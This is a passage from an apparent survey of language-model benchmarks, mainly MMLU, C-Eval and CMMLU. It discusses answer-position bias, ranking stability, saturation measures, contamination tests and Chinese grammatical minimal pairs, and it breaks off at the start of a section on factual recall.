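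The prompts differed as well. HELM and the Harness put "Question:" before each question, and the Harness also added "Choices:" and left out the line naming the subject. With identical prompts, HELM could never give a higher score than the original code, because a letter that is the most probable of all tokens is also the most probable of the four answer letters. But Falcon-7B scored 2.4 points higher on HELM, so the wording or the order of the solved examples must have helped it.

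EleutherAI changed its program to match the original code, and Hugging Face began rerunning its leaderboard. Stanford CRFM later tested the major models with the same five examples per subject and, except for Claude, the same prompts. It also published every prompt and prediction so that others can trace differences in scores.

### Moving the right answer

Models often favour particular answer letters. Zheng, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Are Not Robust Multiple Choice Selectors*, moved the right answer to the same letter in every MMLU question. Alzahrani, Alyahya and colleagues (2024), in *When Benchmarks are Targets*, did the same with eleven models. The table gives zero-shot accuracy (%) for three models from the first paper and, in the last row, one from the second.

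| Model | Original order | All A | All B | All C | All D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-30B | 53.1 | 68.2 | 54.1 | 50.1 | 41.2 |
| Falcon-40B-Instruct | 51.5 | 38.3 | 38.9 | 55.7 | 69.1 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 67.2 | 65.3 | 68.5 | 74.2 | 60.9 |
| Llama-2-7B | 41.8 | 66.4 | 30.4 | 36.3 | 23.4 |

On 1,000 questions whose correct answers were spread evenly across the four options, LLaMA-30B chose A 34.6% of the time and D 15.8%. When every correct answer was moved to A, it scored higher than GPT-3.5-turbo.

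This preference has much less effect on the normal MMLU score, because the right answers are spread over all four letters. GPT-3.5-turbo's four scores average 67.2%, the same as its score in the original order. The averages for LLaMA-30B and Falcon-40B-Instruct are within about a point of their original scores, and Llama-2-7B's average is 2.7 points lower.

A model might favour the letter A or whichever option comes first. To separate these two preferences, Zheng and colleagues shuffled the letters, so that B could label the first option, and in another test removed them. For GPT-3.5-turbo, the standard deviation of accuracy across the four answers was 5.5 points with normal letters, 5.1 with shuffled letters and 1.0 with no letters, so its preference was mostly for letters rather than positions. Position mattered more for some other models, and the accuracy of two Llama-2 models became slightly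 more uneven without letters.

When Alzahrani and colleagues replaced the letters with rare characters such as "§", every model's accuracy fell and most models' preferences became stronger. Changing either the symbols or the scoring method moved Yi-6B from third place to seventh or eighth. Other changes, such as leaving out the subject's name or ending the prompt with "Correct Answer:", had little effect on the ranking.

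Gupta, Pantoja and colleagues (2024), in *Changing Answer Order Can Decrease MMLU Accuracy*, shuffled the options twice and counted how often ten models were right in both the original and a shuffled order. Llama-3-70B-Instruct fell from 80.3% to 75.3%, and Gemma-7B-Instruct from 51.7% to 38.0%. A model can't be right in both orders more often than it is right in one, so this measure can only stay the same or fall, and these are not falls in ordinary accuracy, despite the paper's title.

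Guessing explains most of the fall, so most of what looks like sensitivity to order may be ordinary uncertainty about the answer. If a model reliably answers a share k of the questions and guesses on the rest, it is right in both orders on k + (1 − k)/16 of them, because a guess has a 1 in 16 chance of being right twice. With k estimated from the original score, this formula predicts 75.4% for Llama-3-70B-Instruct and 39.6% for Gemma, close to the measured results. Of the ten models, Falcon-40B-Instruct fell furthest below its predicted score, by 3.6 points.

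### Do current models still have this weakness?

Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*, repeated the test on newer models, again moving the right answer to different letters. The table gives the gap, in percentage points, between each model's MMLU scores when the right answer is at its best and worst letters, with reasoning modes switched off.

| Model | Direct, zero-shot | Direct, five-shot | Step by step, zero-shot | Step by step, five-shot |
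|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 15.3 | 56.9 | 5.1 | 5.5 |
| Qwen3-8B | 6.6 | 6.2 | 5.0 | 3.7 |
| Qwen3-32B | 7.8 | 3.4 | 2.9 | 1.1 |
| Qwen3-235B | 12.1 | 10.1 | 2.7 | 1.3 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 1.6 | 10.1 | 3.4 | 1.0 |
| DeepSeek-V4 | 8.1 | 7.2 | 1.5 | 1.7 |
| GPT-5.2 | 3.6 | 2.2 | 3.6 | 8.1 |

The smallest model is affected more than the rest, which fits the paper's conclusion that larger models are less affected by letter position. But the zero-shot gap for direct answers grows from 6.6 points for Qwen3-8B to 12.1 for Qwen3-235B, and DeepSeek-V4 has a larger gap than its smaller predecessor. Writing out the steps reduces the effect more consistently than increasing model size does, and DeepSeek-V3.2 was almost unaffected in its reasoning mode.

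The weakness is often greater in other languages. On a Chinese translation of MMLU, with step-by-step prompting, the gap was 2.2 points for DeepSeek-V4, 7.6 for DeepSeek-V3.2 and 20.8 for GPT-5.2. The Chinese test used only 25 questions per subject, so chance may explain gaps of 2 or 3 points, but GPT-5.2's gap is far too large to be due to chance.

A model that shows no overall preference for one letter can still change its answers when the options are reordered. Hanna and Feng (2026), in *A, B, C, or Stable?*, gave four models 1,140 MMLU questions with the options rotated through all four positions. An answer counted as changed unless the model chose the same option every time. The last column below uses the same assumptions about guessing as before, under which a model has a 1 in 64 chance of guessing the same option in all four orders.

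| Model | Accuracy (%) | Changed answers (%) | Expected from guessing (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 84.5 | 22.5 | 20.4 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 81.8 | 20.3 | 23.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 74.3 | 31.2 | 33.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 59.1 | 54.7 | 53.7 |

A model's average accuracy can stay steady even when its answers to individual questions change. Claude Haiku 4.5 was about equally accurate whatever the position of the right answer, yet it changed its answer on more than a fifth of the questions. The guessing model again roughly fits the results for all four models. Reasoning made Llama-3.1-8B more accurate and almost removed its preference for certain letters, but the model still changed its answer on about 53% of questions.

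*ABCD* (2026) reports that the order of the options also affects scores on MMLU-Pro, a newer and harder test with ten options per question. Many models do best when the options are in their published order. The paper attributes this to models relying on the position of the options, but models that had memorised the questions would show the same pattern.

### Do broad rankings survive?

One could argue that these faults affect every model, so the ranking should stay roughly right even if the scores are wrong. A simple test is to count the pairs of models that stay in the same order when the method changes. The table gives these counts for the published scores from Gupta and colleagues, Hugging Face, and Alzahrani and colleagues.

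| Change from the original method | Models | Pairs in the same order |
|---|---|---|
| Must be right in two orders (Gupta) | 10 | 44 of 45 |
| HELM (Hugging Face) | 8 | 26 of 28 |
| Harness (Hugging Face) | 8 | 23 of 28 |
| All right answers at A (Alzahrani) | 11 | 40 of 55 |
| All at B (Alzahrani) | 11 | 42 of 55 |
| All at C (Alzahrani) | 11 | 42 of 55 |
| All at D (Alzahrani) | 11 | 51 of 55 |

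Alzahrani and colleagues make the last four results look worse than they are. With every right answer at A, 40 of the 55 pairs of models kept their order. The reported agreement of 0.455 matches the ordinary Kendall correlation, which runs from −1 to 1, but the paper describes its scale as running from 0 for a reversed ranking to 1 for an identical one. On that scale, 0.455 would mean that most pairs had swapped. Ten of the 15 swaps involve Llama-2-7B, which jumped from last place to first because it strongly favoured A. No normal test puts every right answer at the same letter, so these four results show an extreme case.

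The reply therefore holds when models are far apart and are run on the same test with the same program. In Gupta and colleagues' test, the only two models that swapped places were 0.2 points apart to begin with. The reply is much weaker when the scoring method changes. Under the Harness, Falcon-40B overtook LLaMA-65B, which had led by 7.8 points, and Falcon-7B overtook LLaMA-7B, which had led by 9.7 points.

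Comparing scores from different programs is even riskier. LLaMA-30B beats LLaMA-13B by 11.4 points with the original code and by 8.0 with the Harness. But if one developer reports LLaMA-13B's score from the original code (47.0%) and another reports LLaMA-30B's score from the Harness (45.7%), the smaller model appears to be better.

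## Scores above 90 per cent, memorised questions and fresh tests

The best models now score about 90% on MMLU and CMMLU and as high as 94% on C-Eval, where GPT-4 led in 2023 with 68.7%. C-Eval now barely separates the leading models, and some of the rise on all three benchmarks may come from questions that were in the models' training data. When researchers had GPT-4 reword a set of Chinese exam questions, the scores of five of six models fell by 11 to 22 points, although faulty rewording may have caused part of the drop. Memorised answers can't easily explain why models have also improved on newer tests, or why their ranking on one set of newly written questions matches their ranking on C-Eval.

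### Scores in 2026

*DeepSeek-V4* reports scores on all three suites for base models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, and *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) adds a newer model. The table shows accuracy in per cent and includes three harder tests: MMLU-Pro; SuperGPQA, a set of graduate-level questions; and SimpleQA-Verified, a set of questions with short factual answers and no options to choose from.

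| Base model | MMLU | C-Eval | CMMLU | MMLU-Pro | SuperGPQA | SimpleQA-Verified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 87.8 | 90.4 | 88.9 | 65.5 | 45.0 | 28.3 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 88.7 | 92.1 | 90.4 | 68.3 | 46.5 | 30.1 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 90.1 | 93.1 | 90.8 | 73.5 | 53.9 | 55.2 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | – | 92.1 | – | 74.1 | 53.1 | 42.3 |

From V3.2 to V4-Pro, scores rose by 2 to 3 points on the three older suites, compared with 8 on MMLU-Pro and 27 on SimpleQA-Verified. The gains on the older suites were smaller partly because a model that already gets 90% right has few points left to gain. C-Eval still showed progress between the two models, with the error rate falling from 9.6% to 6.9%. That is a 28% reduction, compared with 23% on MMLU-Pro.

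The two Flash models both scored 92.1% on it, although the newer one scored 5.8 points higher on MMLU-Pro and 12.2 points higher on SimpleQA-Verified. The report on the newer model, from September 2026, leaves out MMLU and CMMLU.

Finished chat models score about the same on C-Eval as the best base models. Alibaba Cloud's February 2026 post *Qwen3.5* compares six chat models. Kimi K2.5, from the Chinese company Moonshot, scored highest at 94.0%, followed by Alibaba's Qwen3-Max-Thinking (93.7%), Google's Gemini 3 Pro (93.4%), Alibaba's Qwen3.5 (93.0%), Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 (92.2%) and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 (90.5%). Alibaba also tested the base version of Moonshot's earlier trillion-parameter model, described in *Kimi K2* (2025), which scored 87.4% on MMLU and 91.8% on C-Eval.

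Scores measured by outsiders can differ from these. *Parallelism and Generation Order in Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) lists Gemini 2.5 Pro at 92.9% on MMLU, 89.7% on C-Eval and 89.0% on CMMLU. It also lists Qwen3-Next-80B, a much less prominent model, at 96.8% on MMLU. That is near the top of the 95% to 97% range in which a perfect model could be expected to score, given MMLU's faulty questions. Qwen3-Next-80B may have learned some errors in the answer key, or the scoring may have been unusually lenient, so its higher score is poor evidence that it has more knowledge than Gemini 2.5 Pro.

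Some developers now offer other kinds of evidence. 163 Tencent experts compared the work of the company's *Hy4 preview* on 203 engineering tasks with that of two rival models, without knowing which model had produced each result. Hy4 won 46.8% of its comparisons with GLM 5.3 and lost 40.4%.

### Which C-Eval questions do developers use?

Three of the five base models in Alibaba's comparison score exactly 91.82% on C-Eval, and the other two score 90.48% and 85.50%. Three identical scores would be unlikely on the 12,342 test questions with hidden answers, where each question changes the score by less than a hundredth of a percentage point.

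These figures match 1,235, 1,217 and 1,150 correct answers out of 1,345. C-Eval's test set is much larger, but its validation set has 1,346 questions, whose answers are public. Alibaba therefore probably used the validation questions, perhaps leaving one out. If so, hiding the answers to the test questions did not protect these scores from contamination.

A small test also makes the scores less certain. At 92% on 1,345 questions, the standard error is 0.7 points, so two models have to differ by about 2 points before chance is an unlikely explanation. If DeepSeek also used the validation questions, V4.1-Flash could be slightly better than V4-Flash on this material without a detectable difference in their scores.

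C-Eval can still separate models that differ in their Chinese. In a later post, Alibaba Cloud compared several of its smaller Qwen models with Google's Gemma 4 models. All scored about 93% on MMLU-Redux, a set of expert-checked MMLU questions. On C-Eval, the Gemma models scored about 82.5%, while the Qwen models scored 90% or slightly more. The gap may reflect Chinese knowledge, practice on Chinese exams, or exposure to C-Eval itself.

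### Measuring saturation

In *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) define a benchmark as saturated when the top models' scores are statistically indistinguishable and close to the highest score the test allows. If only the first condition holds, they call this stagnation, because better models may later get distinguishable scores.

They turn the first condition into an index, using the best score s₁, the fifth-best score s₅ and the number of questions n:

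SE(s) = √(s(1 − s) / √n)

R = (s₁ − s₅) / √(SE(s₁)² + SE(s₅)²)

index = exp(−R²)

R is the gap between first and fifth place, measured in standard errors. The index is 1 when all five models tie and approaches 0 as their scores spread out. A value of 0.7 or more counts as high saturation, and 0.9 or more as very high. Of 60 benchmarks used to test language models, 29 reached 0.7, and 14 of those reached 0.9. The 60 include MMLU and C-Eval but not CMMLU.

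For example, the first- and fifth-ranked chat models in Alibaba's post score 94.0% and 92.2% on C-Eval. For these scores, the index is 0.76 (high) with 12,342 questions and 0.91 (very high) with 1,345.

The result depends heavily on an unusual formula for the standard error, which divides by √n instead of the usual n, so 12,342 questions count as only 111. Akhtar and colleagues did this to keep the size of a test from dominating the index. With the ordinary formula, a gap of 1.8 points on 12,342 questions is more than five standard errors, far too large to be chance. On 1,345 questions it is slightly less than two, so chance remains a possible explanation. The leaders on a test that is "saturated" in this sense are close together, but it may still be possible to rank them.

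The index also does not measure the second condition. Akhtar and colleagues use the best score so far in place of the ceiling, so a hard test on which five models do equally badly also gets a high value. Some of the 29 benchmarks may therefore be stagnant rather than saturated.

Of the 60 benchmarks, 52 have public test sets and 8 have private ones, and the two groups had similar index values. Akhtar and colleagues conclude that hiding the test data does not prevent saturation. This is plausible, since developers can train on similar questions without seeing the hidden ones, but eight private benchmarks are too few to rule out a moderate benefit. The comparison also can't show that secrecy fails to prevent memorisation, because models can reach similar top scores by learning the subject. Akhtar and colleagues stress that saturation from such learning is a sign of progress.

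Of the benchmarks less than two years old, 42.9% were saturated, compared with 54.5% of those older than five years, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Larger tests were less saturated, but this is partly a result of the formula, in which a larger n lowers the index for any given gap.

### Removing, shuffling and rewording the questions

Closely bunched high scores don't show why models do well. A more direct way to find out is to alter the questions and see which changes lower the scores. Liu, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Chinese Large Language Models on Discipline Knowledge Acquisition*, did this with M3KE, a suite of 20,477 Chinese exam questions in 71 subjects. They tested six instruction-tuned models with 6 or 7 billion parameters. The original ChatGLM-6B came out before M3KE and the other five after it.

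In one test they removed the question and showed only the four options, reasoning that a model that had memorised the suite might still recognise the right one. In another they shuffled the options, which should lower the score of a model that had learned the letter of each answer. In a third they had GPT-4 reword each question but left the options unchanged, which should make little difference to a model that understands the material but lower the score of one that relies on familiar wording.

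Liu and colleagues report results for four groups of subjects: arts and humanities, social sciences, natural sciences, and other. The table shows the mean of the four, in per cent.

| Model | Original | Question removed | Options shuffled | Question reworded | Reworded and shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGLM-6B | 31.8 | 27.4 | 29.4 | 31.4 | 30.0 |
| ChatGLM2-6B | 48.3 | 27.6 | 47.9 | 37.7 | 36.2 |
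| ChatGLM3-6B | 50.6 | 27.1 | 48.6 | 36.3 | 35.1 |
| InternLM-7B | 53.7 | 27.5 | 50.7 | 40.9 | 39.8 |
| Baichuan2-7B | 52.3 | 25.5 | 46.3 | 30.0 | 29.5 |
| Qwen-7B | 54.0 | 28.1 | 50.3 | 39.1 | 37.3 |

Without the question, every model's score fell to near chance. Liu and colleagues take this to suggest that the newer models may not have trained on the same questions. This is weak evidence, because a model that has memorised a question and its answer may still need to see the question to recall the answer. The result does show that clues in the options alone can't explain scores of around 50%.

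Liu and colleagues also suspect that the original ChatGLM-6B had trained on similar questions, because in natural science it scored slightly higher without the question (27.7%) than with it (25.5%). A simpler explanation is that it was close to guessing both times.

Shuffling the answer options lowered the five newer models' scores by between 0.4 and 6.0 points, so they had mostly not memorised the letter of each answer. They could still have memorised the text of the right option, which shuffling does not change.

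Rewording had a much larger effect. Qwen-7B fell from 54.6% to 39.2% in arts and humanities, and the five newer models lost between 11 and 22 points on average. Baichuan2-7B dropped from third place to last, behind the original ChatGLM-6B. Shuffling the options of the reworded questions lowered scores by only another 0.5 to 1.8 points.

Two further experiments tested for memorisation more directly. In one, Liu and colleagues gave three versions of ChatGLM part of a question and compared each continuation with the original text. Each new version matched the original more closely. Memorisation would produce this result, but so would getting better at predicting the Chinese used in exams.

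They then fine-tuned the original ChatGLM-6B on between 20% and 100% of the M3KE questions. Even when trained on all of them, it scored below the two newer versions overall, though it beat ChatGLM2 at some school levels. A model that had memorised the answers should have scored close to 100%, so this training was evidently too weak for the model to memorise them. The experiment therefore can't show how much a thoroughly contaminated model would gain.

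### Why did rewording hurt so much?

The newer models may have memorised the wording of the exam questions and failed to recall the answers when it changed. They may instead have known the material but depended on the phrasing that exams normally use. Or GPT-4 may have introduced errors when it reworded the questions. Dropping a "not", for example, changes the right answer while the answer key stays the same, and dropping a condition can leave several options correct.

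The scores put a rough limit on the damage. Suppose GPT-4 made a share d of the questions unanswerable, so that models had to guess on them. A model with original accuracy p would then lose

loss = d × (p − 25%)

To explain all of Baichuan2-7B's loss, rewording would have to have damaged 82% of the questions, compared with about 45% for InternLM-7B and ChatGLM2-6B. But all the models answered the same reworded questions, so the damaged share should be the same for each, at most about 45%. That would leave a large part of Baichuan2-7B's loss unexplained. The 45% limit is only approximate, because a damaged question can also steer a model towards a wrong option and lower its score more than guessing would.

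The original ChatGLM-6B lost only 0.4 points on average, but this is poor evidence that the newer models had memorised the suite. A small loss is what one would expect if rewording mainly hurts models that have seen the suite, but ChatGLM-6B also started from a much lower score, and its average combines opposite changes. In natural science its score rose from 25.5% to 31.3%, while in the other three groups it fell by 1.0 to 3.4 points. The natural-science score rose in every test, even with the question removed, so the original 25.5% was probably unusually low, perhaps because the model tended to choose letters that were rare in that part of the answer key.

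Liu and colleagues conclude that newer models retain more but don't have a thorough grasp of the material. The results fit that conclusion, but they would also fit a mixture of memorised wording and questions whose meaning GPT-4 had changed. Liu and colleagues don't describe any check for such changes.

Such a check would be a good first step. In *Improving Cross-Format Robustness in Language Models with Multi-Format Training* (2026), people judged rewritten questions against a rubric. A rewrite passes if it keeps the key entities, conditions, period, comparisons and negations. Applying this rubric to a random sample of the M3KE questions would give an estimate of d, and rescoring the models on the rewrites that pass would remove most of the damage from the results.

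Separating memorised wording from fragile understanding takes new questions. Researchers could write exam questions after a model's release, reword them in the same way and compare the losses:

loss from memorised wording ≈ loss on M3KE − loss on new questions

The model can't have memorised the new questions, so any points it loses on them must be due to fragile understanding or damage. If Qwen-7B lost 15 points on M3KE but only 3 on new questions of similar difficulty, memorised wording would be the main cause of the M3KE loss. It would explain almost none of that loss if the model had lost 14 points on the new questions instead.

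### Questions the models could not have seen

Several Chinese tests use only new questions. GAOKAO-Eval, from 2024, gave new college entrance papers to models released before the exam, so the models could not have been trained on the finished papers. Unlike human candidates, the models did about as well on hard questions as on easier ones, and their scores varied widely between questions of similar difficulty. So even without contamination, a model may fail unexpectedly on some questions despite a total mark that would indicate steady competence in a pupil.

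LLMEval-Fair draws a new selection from a private bank of 220,000 questions for each test, so a developer who saw one selection would learn little about the next. Outsiders can't inspect the bank for faulty questions, so they have to trust the team that runs it. C2LEVA, which covers 22 tasks in Chinese and English, automatically renews its test data so that models can't rely on memorising a published version. This only helps if the new questions are as hard as the old ones.

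*Encyclo-K* (2025) composes new questions from a stock of separate knowledge statements. A model may have read the facts, but it is unlikely to have seen the finished question. The table shows the results for seven Qwen3 models with reasoning switched on, alongside the C-Eval scores that Alibaba reported for them, all in per cent.

| Parameters | C-Eval | Encyclo-K |
|---|---|---|
| 235 billion | 89.6 | 43.3 |
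| 32 billion | 87.3 | 37.3 |
| 30 billion | 86.6 | 31.6 |
| 14 billion | 86.2 | 30.8 |
| 4 billion | 77.5 | 23.6 |
| 1.7 billion | 68.1 | 18.3 |
| 0.6 billion | 50.4 | 16.0 |

Both tests rank the models in the same order. They differ in format and difficulty, so the lower scores on Encyclo-K don't mean that half of the C-Eval score comes from memorisation. C-Eval now separates small models better than large ones. The largest model leads the 14-billion-parameter one by 3.4 points on C-Eval and 12.5 on Encyclo-K, while the two smallest models are 17.7 points apart on C-Eval and 2.3 on Encyclo-K.

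This agreement is weaker evidence against contamination than it looks. All seven models come from one developer and probably had similar exposure to C-Eval, and larger models should do better on both tests anyway. If one company's models had memorised C-Eval and another's had not, the two tests should rank the companies' models differently, but a comparison within the Qwen3 family can't detect this.

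Reasoning also helps more on the new questions. Turning it on raised the largest model's score by 14.7 points on Encyclo-K, from 28.6% to 43.3%, compared with 3.5 points on C-Eval. The smaller gain on C-Eval could be because the model had memorised the questions or because they are easy for it.

Developers can also test a base model without questions by measuring how well it predicts new text. *Uncheatable Eval* (2026) does this through compression. The better a model predicts a text, the smaller the file the text can be compressed into, so lower scores are better. The Qwen3 base models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters scored 8.72, 7.75 and 7.15. Their slightly larger successors in the Qwen3.5 family scored 8.62, 7.75 and 6.98. By this measure, the new generation was only slightly better at similar sizes.

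DeepSeek ran a similar test on internal documents, private code and academic material that it had kept out of training. V4.1-Flash predicted every set better than V4-Flash and V4-Pro did, even though its C-Eval score was the same as V4-Flash's and a point below V4-Pro's. The test shows an improvement that did not appear in the C-Eval scores, but nobody outside the company can repeat it, and predicting a document well is not the same as answering questions about it.

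### How much of the rise is memory?

GPT-4's five-shot score on C-Eval was 68.7% in 2023, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro's is 93.1%. Suppose a model knew no more than GPT-4 did then but had memorised a share c of the answers, regardless of how hard the questions were. Its score would be

p = c + (1 − c) × 68.7%

To reach 93.1%, the model would need to have memorised 78% of the answers. Even if memorisation explained only half of the rise, it would need to have memorised about 64%, because it could already give most of those answers without memorising them. A few leaked questions therefore can't explain the increase, but a complete copy of a public answer key, such as CMMLU's, could.

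C-Eval scores have risen more than CMMLU scores, which is weak evidence against CMMLU's public answer key as the main source of the gains. If leaked answers were the main cause, CMMLU scores should have risen more, at least where developers use C-Eval's hidden test. In 2023, GPT-4, ChatGPT, LLaMA-65B and ChatGLM-6B all scored 1 to 4 points higher on CMMLU. Now the DeepSeek models score 1.5 to 2.3 points higher on C-Eval, and Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's o3 also do slightly better there. The evidence is weak because C-Eval has a larger share of science and mathematics, where models have improved a great deal, and CMMLU's faulty questions matter more as scores approach 100%. Developers may also have used C-Eval's public questions, as Alibaba apparently did.

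The gains on other tests are stronger evidence of ability. Alibaba's Qwen3.5 base model ties with two older ones on C-Eval at 91.82%, but scored 58.0% on SuperGPQA, against 42.8% and 44.9% for the other two. DeepSeek-V4-Pro nearly doubled V3.2's score on SimpleQA-Verified, where a model has to produce the fact itself. Contamination with C-Eval or CMMLU would not produce these gains. SuperGPQA and SimpleQA-Verified are also public, so their questions could have leaked into training data, but DeepSeek also saw progress on its own unpublished text.

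Some of the rise in scores fits neither category. Practice on other multiple-choice questions explained most of newer base models' advantage on MMLU at equal training compute. It probably also explains part of the gap between 2023 and 2026 models on the Chinese suites, though nobody has measured how much.

The evidence is consistent with a large gain in ability, but memorised questions may also have raised scores by an unknown and possibly substantial amount. The M3KE results aren't enough to estimate that amount for current models, because all six models date from 2023 and had at most 7 billion parameters. Developers could estimate it for their own models by searching the training data for each C-Eval and CMMLU question and reporting separate scores for the questions they find and those they don't. The two groups would have to be equally difficult, since widely copied questions may also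 be easier.

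## Chinese abilities that exam questions leave out

The questions in C-Eval and CMMLU are in Chinese, but most test knowledge of a subject rather than command of the language. A model can be good at one and poor at the other. A Chinese BERT with 110 million parameters judged Chinese grammar better than GPT-3, which has 175 billion. GPT-4o scored 95.3 on general-knowledge questions in Chinese, but only 24.0 on questions about topics that have an article only in the Chinese Wikipedia. Average exam scores predict how well models recall facts without answer choices, but two models with nearly the same exam score can differ by 12 points in recall.

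### How a minimal pair works

A minimal pair is two sentences that differ in one feature, which makes one acceptable to native speakers and the other unacceptable. A model passes if it gives the acceptable sentence the higher probability, so guessing scores 50%. The model doesn't have to follow instructions or know grammatical terms. CLUE's diagnostic set instead tests whether a model can tell if one sentence implies another.

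Many Chinese pairs test classifiers, the words that stand between a number and a noun, like "sheets" in "three sheets of paper". The noun limits which classifiers are possible. For example:

- 那边站着八位舞者 (Eight dancers are standing there)
- 那边站着八条舞者 (the same, with the wrong classifier)

位 (*wei*) is a polite classifier for people, and 条 (*tiao*) is mostly for long, thin things. A model like GPT-3 processes text from left to right, so it gives the two sentences the same probability up to "eight". Suppose it then gives *wei* a probability of 10% and *tiao* 5%, and gives "dancers" 1% after *wei* but 0.01% after *tiao*. The endings have probabilities of 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001 and 0.05 × 0.0001 = 0.000005, so the acceptable sentence is 200 times as probable, mostly because of the noun.

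BERT uses the text on both sides of a word, so testers hide each token in turn and add up the log probabilities BERT assigns to the hidden tokens. BERT's input includes the noun when it predicts the classifier, so its scores are not strictly comparable with GPT-3's.

Other pairs test aspect markers, which show how an action relates to time. 她没有吃过蛋糕 ("She has never eaten cake") is acceptable, but replacing 过 (*guo*) with 了 (*le*), which usually marks a completed action, makes it unacceptable.

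### Faulty pairs and a 26-million-parameter model

For *CLiMP*, Xiang, Yang and colleagues (2021) generated 1,000 pairs of sentences, one acceptable and one not, for each of 16 grammatical contrasts. Chinese BERT chose the acceptable sentence 81.8% of the time, compared with 95.8% for people. Ten simpler models scored between 55.9% and 66.0%. BERT did well on classifiers (92.9%) but was close to guessing (50.8%) on binding, which here means choosing between "himself" and "herself".

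Some of CLiMP's hardest items were faulty. In *SLING*, Song, Krishna and colleagues (2022) checked CLiMP's first 50 pairs on the *ba* construction, which moves the object in front of the verb. Six had the wrong label, at least nine had two acceptable sentences, and four made no sense. In one pair, the supposedly unacceptable sentence was "Wu was investigated by the library", which is odd but grammatical. The binding items used names that don't always reveal a person's gender. Low scores on these constructions are therefore weak evidence that the models handle them badly.

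Human judges can catch such faults, but they are slow and expensive. Language models are cheaper judges, but they favour pairs that are already easy for models, according to *LLM Validation Makes Minimal-Pair Benchmarks Easier for Language Models* (2026), which studied English and Quebec French.

Song and colleagues built their own test mainly from sentences that linguists had already parsed. It has 38 types of sentence pairs, with 1,000 pairs of each type. Chinese BERT scored highest of 18 models, at 84.8%, while people scored 97.1%. GPT-3 scored 74.6%, slightly below the 75.5% of an older kind of network with only 26 million parameters. Four model families were tested in two sizes, and the larger model did better in two families and worse in the other two.

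GPT-3's low average comes mostly from one of the nine groups of constructions. Chinese questions of the form "A or B?" can't end in the question particle *ma*, and GPT-3 chose correctly on only 14.9% of the pairs that test this rule, while BERT did so on 93.1%. Without this group, GPT-3 averages 82.0% and BERT 83.8%.

A score of 14.9% is far below chance, so GPT-3 consistently rated the wrong sentence higher. The scoring method may be partly to blame. Song and colleagues averaged log probabilities over tokens to avoid penalising long sentences, but this can favour a sentence with an extra, predictable word. For example, if a ten-token sentence has an average log probability of −4, adding a token with a log probability of −2 raises the average to −42/11, or about −3.8. The longer sentence then scores higher, although its total probability is lower. *Ma* is a very common way to end a question,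 so it could easily have this effect.

### Which constructions stay hard?

In *ZhoBLiMP*, Liu, Shen and colleagues (2024) covered more grammar, with 118 types of pair in 15 groups. They also trained their own Zh-Pythia models on up to 3 billion tokens from Chinese books, so that models of different sizes had learned from the same text. The table gives accuracy in per cent for the smallest and largest Zh-Pythia models, two Qwen2.5 models from Alibaba, and people.

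| Construction | Zh-Pythia 14M | Zh-Pythia 1.4B | Qwen2.5 0.5B | Qwen2.5 32B | Human |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verb phrases, including aspect | 89.8 | 94.0 | 92.1 | 90.6 | 93.9 |
| *Ba* construction | 75.1 | 86.1 | 79.1 | 85.4 | 96.2 |
| Classifiers | 48.6 | 79.3 | 67.1 | 72.7 | 94.0 |
| Reflexives ("himself") | 43.6 | 56.4 | 55.2 | 63.4 | 85.6 |
| Quantifiers | 51.4 | 49.9 | 31.5 | 71.2 | 96.4 |
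| Ellipsis | 34.9 | 50.9 | 51.1 | 54.1 | 92.1 |
| All constructions | 69.9 | 83.0 | 80.0 | 82.9 | 94.6 |

Model size helped at first and then hardly mattered. Zh-Pythia reached 80.3% with 160 million parameters, and the 410-million-parameter version scored within a point of the largest. Qwen2.5 gained only 2.9 points from a 64-fold increase in size. English models levelled off at a similar size on a similar English test.

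Some scores rose even though the average stayed flat. Qwen2.5 improved by 40 points on quantifiers, which include pairs like "No one ate more than nine sweets" and "No one ate at least nine sweets". Of the 118 types, 23 stayed at 70% or below for every size of Zh-Pythia, but 13 of those improved steadily as the models grew.

Accuracy on ellipsis remained close to chance, but the test pairs may be part of the reason. One pair contrasts "You played the violin, and we played too" with "You laughed all day, and we laughed too". These sentences describe different events, so a model might prefer one because its words are more common. The human scores are also less certain than they look, because people judged only five pairs of each type. Quantifiers have two types, so their human score is based on ten pairs.

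The difficulty with reflexives is better established. *Language Models at the Syntax-Semantics Interface* (Yang, 2025) tested 21 models, including GPT-4o, on *ziji* ("self"), which can refer to someone outside its own clause. In "Jack said that this book deceived *ziji*", it must mean Jack, because the book is not alive. In "Jack knew that I trusted *ziji*", it can only mean the speaker. None of the models consistently matched native speakers. They relied heavily on word order and used noun meanings better than verb meanings. The verb "flatter", for example, suggests that *ziji* is someone other than the flatterer.

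Even classifiers are difficult when a model has to choose from all of them. In *From BERT to LLMs*, Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2025) removed the classifier from real sentences and had models rank 172 candidates. Chinese BERT ranked the original classifier first 62.3% of the time, DeepSeek-R1 59.6% and GPT-4 50.7%. Qwen3 scored 31.8% with 1.7 billion parameters and 33.5% with 4 billion, while the same increase in size raised C-Eval scores by 9 to 11 points.

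These figures understate how well the models choose classifiers, because many nouns take several and only the original classifier counted as correct. Zhang and colleagues also tested the models differently, using probabilities for BERT and Qwen3 but asking GPT-4 and DeepSeek-R1 to name a classifier.

Model size matters more on explicit questions about grammar. *CPG-EVAL* (2025) tested whether models could match example sentences to grammar points taught to learners of Chinese. Some small models did as well as large ones on single sentences, but in batches the large models were clearly better and small ones often scored below the random baseline. Such tasks also require models to follow instructions. *Assessing the Impact of Language Disparity on Multilingual Linguistic Ability* (2026) cites English results in which models scored near chance when asked whether a sentence was grammatical, even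 though the probabilities they assigned to sentences agreed much better with human judgements. A chatbot may therefore use grammar well even if it explains it badly.

### Recalling facts without options

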